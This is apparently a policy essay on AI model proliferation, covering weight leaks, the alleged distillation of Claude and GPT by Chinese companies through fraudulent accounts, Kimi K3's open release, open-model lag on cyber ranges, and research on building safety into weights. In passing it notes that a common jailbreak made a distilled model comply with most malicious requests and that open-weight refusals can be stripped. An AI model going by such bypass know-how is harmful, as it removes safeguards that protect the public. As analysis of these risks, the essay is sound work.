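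Holders also differ in reliability. One careless holder with a 20% chance of leaking the weights adds more risk than a hundred careful holders with a 0.1% chance each. An organisation that receives the weights counts as many holders, because any employee with access to the file could copy it. Mistral chose which customers received its model, but an employee of one of them posted it.

### Prosecution and access

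The best-known criminal case against an AI insider concerned trade secrets rather than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while involved with Chinese technology companies. According to US prosecutors, he pasted material into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. This method would not work for a terabyte of weights. Convictions like Ding's come after the copying, but they may deter other employees who value their careers. They are less likely to stop someone who leaks on principle.

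Someone can also gain unauthorised access to a model without getting its weights, for example by using a stolen password for an unreleased system. The intruder can use the model, perhaps to do serious damage, until the developer notices and closes the account. A report that outsiders have "got into" a secret model may describe this kind of access or a theft of the weights, and only the theft puts the model permanently out of the developer's control.

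The senators asked Meta whether it had considered giving researchers access through an online service or a restricted environment on its own machines. The same choice arises for a settlement that shares a model among several states, auditors or companies. If five states each let 200 people handle the weights, and each person has a 0.1% chance (*p*) of leaking them, the chance of a leak is 63%, compared with 18% if only one state has access. The state with the weakest vetting may account for most of the risk, and the others can do little about it.

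Auditors can do much of their work without a copy of the weights, by testing the model on the developer's machines under supervision. Governments are harder to satisfy, because whoever runs the servers could cut off their access in a dispute, which gives them a strong reason to demand a copy. The parties could instead keep the weights in one jointly guarded data centre, where any copying needs approval from officials of two states. This keeps the number of holders small and makes collusion harder, since the officials would have to trust each other across a border. But each government would have to accept that it can't take the model home, and the government hosting the data centre could still seize the weights.

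## The distillation of Claude and GPT

Vetting staff and guarding the weights do not protect a developer against distillation, which needs only the answers that the developer sells.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation the existing model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015, when they trained small models to match the output probabilities of large ones. Call the prompt and all the text before position *t* the context *c*ₜ. The teacher gives each possible next token *v* a probability *P*(*v* | *c*ₜ), the student gives it *Q*(*v* | *c*ₜ), and training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

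*L*₁ = −Σₜ Σᵥ *P*(*v* | *c*ₜ) log *Q*(*v* | *c*ₜ)

The inner sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and the outer sum covers every position in the text. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives "sunny" 60%, "cold" 30% and "mild" 10% as the next word of a weather report, the student learns all three numbers from that one position.

Paid services return text without the full probabilities, so their customers cannot use this method. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that what people now call distillation is really training on synthetic data. The imitator collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each saved token *y*ₜ by minimising

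*L*₂ = −Σₜ log *Q*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the teacher drew each *y*ₜ from *P*(· | *c*ₜ)

This is the negative log-probability of the teacher's text. Averaged over many samples, *L*₂ equals *L*₁, so with unlimited text both methods have the same target. But a single sample contains only "sunny", and the student needs many similar sentences to learn that "cold" was half as likely. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate *P* in full and use the first formula, so a stolen or open model is a better teacher than one behind a paid service.

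Two university projects show how little the second method can cost. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) started from the smallest LLaMA model, and the s1 project (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

| | Alpaca | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Teacher | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
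| Examples | 52,000 | 1,000 |
| Training | 3 hours on 8 A100 chips | 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips |
| Cost | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | About $20 for training, at $3 per chip-hour |
| Result | 90 wins to the teacher's 89 in blind comparisons | 17 of 30 problems on a mathematics contest, up from 8 |

Alpaca's near-tie was less impressive than it looked. Later in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues) tested several open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the fine-tuning improved scores on standard tests little or not at all, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not what it knew. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding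 imitation data.

This changed with reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its working, including false starts and checks, before its final answer. An answer of "204" teaches a student almost nothing about the next problem, but a trace shows how to split a problem into cases or test a result, which helps with other problems too. The s1 student beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the contest. On a test of graduate-level science it scored 60% to o1-preview's 73%, probably because that test depends more on knowledge that a thousand worked solutions cannot supply. The $20 does not include Alibaba's training of the base model on 18 trillion tokens.

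### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data to train a rival model without permission. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to the online journal Just Security.

Anthropic made the first accusations with detailed numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. The company does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said it had traced some of the accounts to individual researchers or senior staff.

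A larger case followed within months. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to these operators, who it said had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). The operators' targets included software engineering and long tasks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

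An exchange can be as short as a line or as long as a small book, so these counts are a poor measure of the amount of text. Lambert guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column of the table applies his guess to all four companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
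| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on 20 billion tokens of such material, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. At his rate, DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude was only large enough for an experiment, while MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough to make a difference in training.

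The US government adopted the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memo on the campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model for its new Kimi K3.

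K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, described in The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is good evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how much K3 learned from it. Other researchers objected that the government had produced no evidence for its claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

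On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the broadest accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They judged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

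The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's distillation cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later published new versions of R1 and V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one, but the error makes the rest of the list harder to trust.

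China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusation baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, objected to the geographical restrictions in American user agreements, and threatened countermeasures. It did not address the fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also not immediately answered Reuters about the June letter.

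### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Chinese companies likely distilled American models on a large scale. How much they gained is less clear, and the agencies' word "core" is stronger than most of the technical evidence supports.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the effect of distillation is oversold. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers mostly use a teacher model's text early in training, to give the student model some initial ability on a kind of problem. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training strengthens or weakens the student's own tendencies, so the student has to make its own attempts, and another model's solutions are a poor substitute. The usual bottlenecks are good practice tasks and reliable ways to check answers, which the teacher's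 text doesn't provide.

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains evidence for both sides. The company trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without any example traces. Its score on the contest that the s1 team used rose from 16% to 71%, and the full R1, which started with some example traces, reached 80%. But when DeepSeek tried both methods on a much smaller Qwen model, the model scored 47% after reinforcement learning alone and 73% after distillation from R1. Distillation therefore seems to help most when the model being trained is small or its owner is short of computing power. R1-Zero may also have benefited from distillation indirectly, because it was built on V3, and the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models for V3 as well.

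Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects distillation to help less and less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. He still thinks it is very useful when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. In his experience, the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller one sometimes works better. He also thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3, whereas the agencies say Moonshot extracted significant Fable data to train it. Lambert's view fits the dates better. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted Fable, and Anthropic disabled access to it worldwide. Moonshot presented K3 less than five weeks later. It could have added some Fable data at the end of training, but it could hardly have built the model on it.

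Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. MiniMax's behaviour gives this claim some support. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so its staff evidently thought a better teacher model was worth switching to. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a more general reason to suspect some kind of copying. Developers with little computing power are unlikely to discover new methods faster than developers with a lot of it, so when they keep pace, imitation is a natural explanation, though imitation also includes reading published papers.

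Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter chip controls. Zyphra distils other developers' models too, as Beren says openly, and Lambert's team used large amounts of synthetic data for Olmo 3.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how much distillation has helped Chinese companies with how they would do without it. Beren thinks they use American models as teachers because the models are far cheaper than human experts, whom American developers pay billions of dollars to write out solutions. China has plenty of such experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be only a temporary setback, though a worse one for independent companies than for large technology firms with their own data. On this view, distillation may have saved Chinese companies a good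 deal of time and money, but ending it would not stop them.

Claude Mythos Preview offers a partial test of how much access to the teacher model matters. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it in April 2026, so imitators have had to learn from weaker models. If Chinese models match it about as quickly as they matched earlier American models that were on general sale, access to the teacher cannot have mattered very much.

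### Defences and what they cost honest customers

Answers that customers can use can usually also be used to train another model, so most defences try to identify which customers are imitators. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to imitators, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 23,750 imitators' accounts and almost 50,000 accounts belonging to honest customers.

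Usage limits on each account do little to prevent distillation. The operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account, which is an ordinary day's work for a programmer. Anthropic also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because imitators used these routes most, but the stricter checks burden the legitimate users who are least able to cope with delays and paperwork.

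The agencies also recommend making the data that imitators collect less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists among the options shortening the reasoning in a model's answers, varying their style, and sending suspected imitators to a weaker model without telling them. Imitators then have to check everything they collect. The effect is worse for honest customers flagged by mistake, who get poorer help and no explanation. The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because otherwise published test results might describe a model that nobody else is using.

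Another option is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs to limit what anyone can learn from them. Customers receive the same outputs that are used to train a student model, so the noise also makes the answers customers get less accurate, and stronger protection reduces accuracy further.

Hiding the reasoning traces does less harm, because many customers need only the result. According to Lambert, this is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces soon after introducing them. Customers lose a way of checking how the model reached its answer, and academic projects like s1 lose a source of training data. The s1 team soon switched to traces from DeepSeek's R1, whose weights and traces are open, and s1's scores stayed about the same or improved. Hiding traces works only until there is an open model of similar ability whose traces are visible.

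The law adds little protection so far. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that distilling a competitor's model generally breaches the provider's terms of service, but American export controls do not cover it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about distillation attempts since April, though Anthropic thinks antitrust rules still hinder this. In *The Distillation Panic*, bayesiansapien (2026) summarises an essay in which Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard training technique together with fraud. Lambert fears that bills written in those terms will burden American companies that build on Chinese open models.

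### How distilled abilities reach small actors

A small actor can repeat the s1 experiment in an afternoon, but the resulting model will be good at only a narrow range of tasks and have no more knowledge than the open model it started from. Producing a model close to Claude takes far more money and computing power. Four hundred billion tokens would cost $4 million at an assumed price of $10 per million, and the reinforcement learning that follows takes a large cluster because the student model has to generate millions of its own attempts. Anthropic says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

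Small actors get most of the benefit of distillation indirectly. A large company pays for the answers and the training, then publishes the weights for anyone to download. Moonshot did this with its Kimi models. Other developers can train on the open model's output without breaking anyone's terms. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American company that trained its Inkling model from scratch but used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's habits reached Inkling legally. This also lends some support to the Commerce Ministry's complaint about double standards, although Thinking Machines used a model that its developer had chosen to share.

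Distillation tends not to preserve safeguards. The student model learns to solve the problems in its training data, but it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while American models complied with 8%. This difference matters less when the weights are open, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals.

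Some abilities may not transfer because the teacher model won't display them. If Claude refuses to write attack software, a student model gets no examples of it. This probably offers little protection, because a student that has learned to find and fix bugs from Claude's ordinary programming work has learned most of what it takes to exploit them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) contains two scenarios in which distillation helps decide who leads in AI. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. Abilities that first appear in 2028 reach China in 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to fix their software and set the rules, and the United States can negotiate with China from a position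 of strength. In the second scenario, the government does not act. Chinese companies keep distilling American models and using American chips in foreign data centres, and their models are only a few months behind. Competition discourages both sides from taking precautions, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

The scenarios change chip controls and distillation together, so they don't estimate the effect of distillation alone. The rest of the paper suggests chips matter more. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study that estimates the United States would have about eleven times China's computing power if controls tighten. Anthropic also notes that fewer chips would make distillation itself less effective. Lambert agrees that restricting chips would do far more than restricting distillation,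 and thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible.

The American dominance in the first scenario also makes distillation easier. American AI is the backbone of the world economy, so American companies sell answers to customers nearly everywhere, and each new market gives imitators more places to buy them. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds enough training of its own. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, from which he thinks Anthropic had distilled it. This counts against the view of Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who seems to think that imitation would not matter much because companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us".

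Anthropic's paper is mainly concerned with the Chinese government and says much less about other actors. It warns that any state or non-state actor can misuse an open-weight model, but it also expects Chinese companies to publish fewer of their best models. A lead of 12 to 24 months is long enough to fix a great deal of software, but it is not a lasting monopoly. If a Chinese company publishes its weights in 2030, small actors will have the abilities of 2028's leading models while the settlement is still new.

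### Whether a settlement can sell access

A settlement that wants its members to share in the benefits of advanced AI will probably sell or give away access to it. Reducing the total number of answers the AI gives would not prevent imitation. The operators linked to Alibaba sent about 640,000 messages a day, which would be 0.3% of the traffic of a service that handled 200 million exchanges a day. Such a service would have to turn away nearly all its honest customers before the remaining answers were too few to train on.

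Selling narrower access to a model would protect it better. Lambert says that developers who consider their models too valuable to let others copy can make them available only through their own products, though he doubts that any leading company will stop selling direct access soon. A product that returns a tested drug candidate or a repaired program reveals less about the model than a conversation in which the customer chooses every question. A settlement could also keep its strongest model for internal use and sell a weaker one, so that imitators could learn only from that. Either choice would let a few people decide what everyone else may ask, and the other members would join a settlement partly to avoid that.

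The remaining option is to sell the answers without restriction and control the chips. An imitator without a large cluster can still make something like s1, but cannot do the reinforcement learning that would bring a student close to a frontier teacher. This limit depends on large clusters staying expensive. Closing an account does not delete the answers its user has saved. Whoever collected 28.8 million exchanges in the spring of 2026 can use them again on a stronger base model in 2030, when the training will need fewer chips.

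## Kimi K3 and other open releases

Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, put its model Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. K3 was then the largest open-weight model, and it came close enough to the leading American models to start a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict open weights. Its release gives a fairly good indication of how long a capability remains available only in closed models.

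### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Like Mistral Large 4, K3 is a mixture of experts, and it uses 16 of its 896 experts at each step. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the files at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The table compares the two models, using Solaiman and colleagues' figures of 20% extra memory for the cache and $25,000 per H100 chip.

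| | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.05 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Files at about 4.5 bits per parameter | 610 GB | 1.56 TB |
| Copying at 1 gigabit/s | 1.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Memory, including cache | 730 GB | 1.87 TB |
| H100 chips needed | 10 | 24 |
| Price of those chips | $250,000 | $600,000 |

K3 does not fit on the Apple desktop that ran Mistral's model. Even with the same compression as Unsloth's 1-bit version of Mistral Large 4, it would take about 620 gigabytes of memory, and the desktop has 512. But a small actor can rent 24 chips to run it. At $3 per chip-hour, they cost $72 an hour, or about $12,000 a week.

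The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* notes that Reuters expected the cost of hardware to keep most users from running K3 themselves. They can use K3 without running it, because seven companies were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day of the release. Most of them charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If Moonshot bans a customer, the customer can go to one of the others, though those companies can monitor their customers too.

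The licence mainly affects large businesses and places almost no conditions on small actors. Companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

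### How far open models lag

Moonshot says K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 ranked fourth worldwide on Artificial Analysis's general index. A ranking doesn't show how much time defenders have, so several groups measure the open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

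Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. A developer can't easily catch up on this index by doing well on a single test. However, a general score is a poor guide to any particular danger, and many of the underlying benchmarks are public, so developers can train for them.

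Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's average gap as 8 points, but the gap was 5 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The gap on any given date depends on whose model came out most recently.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, also estimated for itself that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 1.74-fold increase takes them 4.4 months (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5 is 1.74). Mozilla finds that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models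 would catch up in about eleven months. A small number of models is weak evidence for that projection, and a developer that catches up partly by imitation would probably slow down as it ran out of things to imitate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

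One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

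AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range suggests.

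AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence in long tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The results don't cover biology or other fields.

Open models can also be cheaper for an attacker to use. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. With a cheaper model, an attacker on a fixed budget can make many more attempts, which can make up for some lack of skill.

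All these lags are counted from the closed model's release. Developers have their models for some time before then, so their own lead over open models is longer. For everyone else, the release date is the better starting point because it is roughly when defenders can begin to use the model. The adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. This buffer is short if open models follow within four to seven months.

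The buffer is longer if "wide availability" means anyone can run the model at home. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, which costs under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with a few tens of billions of parameters. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The lag is probably longer for cyberattacks that take hundreds of steps, because small models tend to lose track of long tasks.

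| Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | About 4 months | An index of many benchmarks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of tasks, from METR's data |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Narrow cyber tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro | Simulated attack on a network |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Models that fit on a gaming card |

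### The 32-step attack as a test of the lag

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open-weight models followed with the lag AISI estimated, one would complete it between August and November. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat this jump in ability.

Kimi K3, an open model, reached that level slightly early. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. The institutes tested it as a hosted service four days before Moonshot published the weights, so the lag from Mythos Preview to a downloadable model was between three and four months.

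However, K3 completed the range in only one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. As of early December, no public result appeared to show an open-weight model completing the range as reliably as the leading closed models.

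Reliability matters less if the attacker can try again. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90). A full run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 22 runs would cost less than $2,000, and K3 is cheaper. Against a real company, though, each failed attempt might set off an alarm. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, and its designers built in a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone gives it access and tells it to.

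K3 did much worse at building attacks on well-protected software. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious attacks run code of the attacker's choice. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

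Closed models have since solved harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Zero Energy will be a better test of the lag than The Last Ones because it has no deliberately planted attack path for a model to follow.

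### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The strongest open release up to December was probably Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot started selling it in late October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights in early November. Moonshot built it by giving K3 a large additional round of reinforcement learning. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, of which 104 billion are active at a time. The table shows a selection of Moonshot's own results, taken from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

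| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard exam questions) | 39.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

On the first two tests, K3.1 Pro equals or beats closed models that were one to two months old, but it is far behind on the science tests. A single figure for the lag doesn't show differences this large, and open models may catch up on other abilities before those that matter most for weapons.

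Developers also choose which test results to publish. The company Arena ranks models by their performance in real users' sessions, using signals such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall, a less flattering result than most of those in Moonshot's table.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, and its successor scored 74.7% three months later. Moonshot ran the second test itself, perhaps with a different setup, but the rise is too large to dismiss. The score rose even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from training to limit misuse.

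Mistral, another open developer, has done the opposite by advertising Large 4's cyber ability. It reports a score of 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and repairing flaws. Its co-founder Guillaume Lample says that other laboratories focus less on code and cyber defence, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. Someone looking for a model to misuse can choose any open model, so Moonshot's restraint helps only if the alternatives are weaker.

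### Attempts to build safety into the weights

Anyone who has a copy of an open model can remove its safeguards, so researchers have looked for protection that survives further training. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which automatic filters had removed documents about dangerous biology. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without lowering their performance on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as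 well as models with safeguards added after training.

The result has two important limits. First, the models were trained on about 550 billion tokens, and even the largest attack used less than 0.1% as much text. A state or a well-funded company could use far more. Second, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user gives it the right documents or a search tool.

Filtering seems to work less well for cyberattacks, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rough test of this. The released model solved 81% of the problems on Moonshot's internal test of building attacks, and a version without the restrictions solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The restrictions doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved about nine-tenths as many problems. An October version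 of V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, which usually publishes its weights, scored 85.7% on the same test.

Filters also make mistakes, and a large model can learn a lot from a few missed documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud, Gema et al., 2025) describes a method meant to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete before release. During training, text labelled as dangerous changes only the weights in that part. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia more cleanly than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an older method meant to erase knowledge after training. Nobody has shown that this works in a model the size of K3.

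Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the result would be, rather than trying to make the safeguards permanent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

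Testing a version of a model modified to be as dangerous as possible is much more informative than testing the version trained to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI was better placed than most attackers to produce the dangerous version. But the result is only valid for the methods and tools available at the time. People with copies of gpt-oss will have better methods and tools in 2030, and OpenAI can't undo the release if a later test gives a worse result.

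### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, three days before K3's weights appeared, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open weights (original version in Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). More than 70 had signed within days, and a later copy lists more than 250 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

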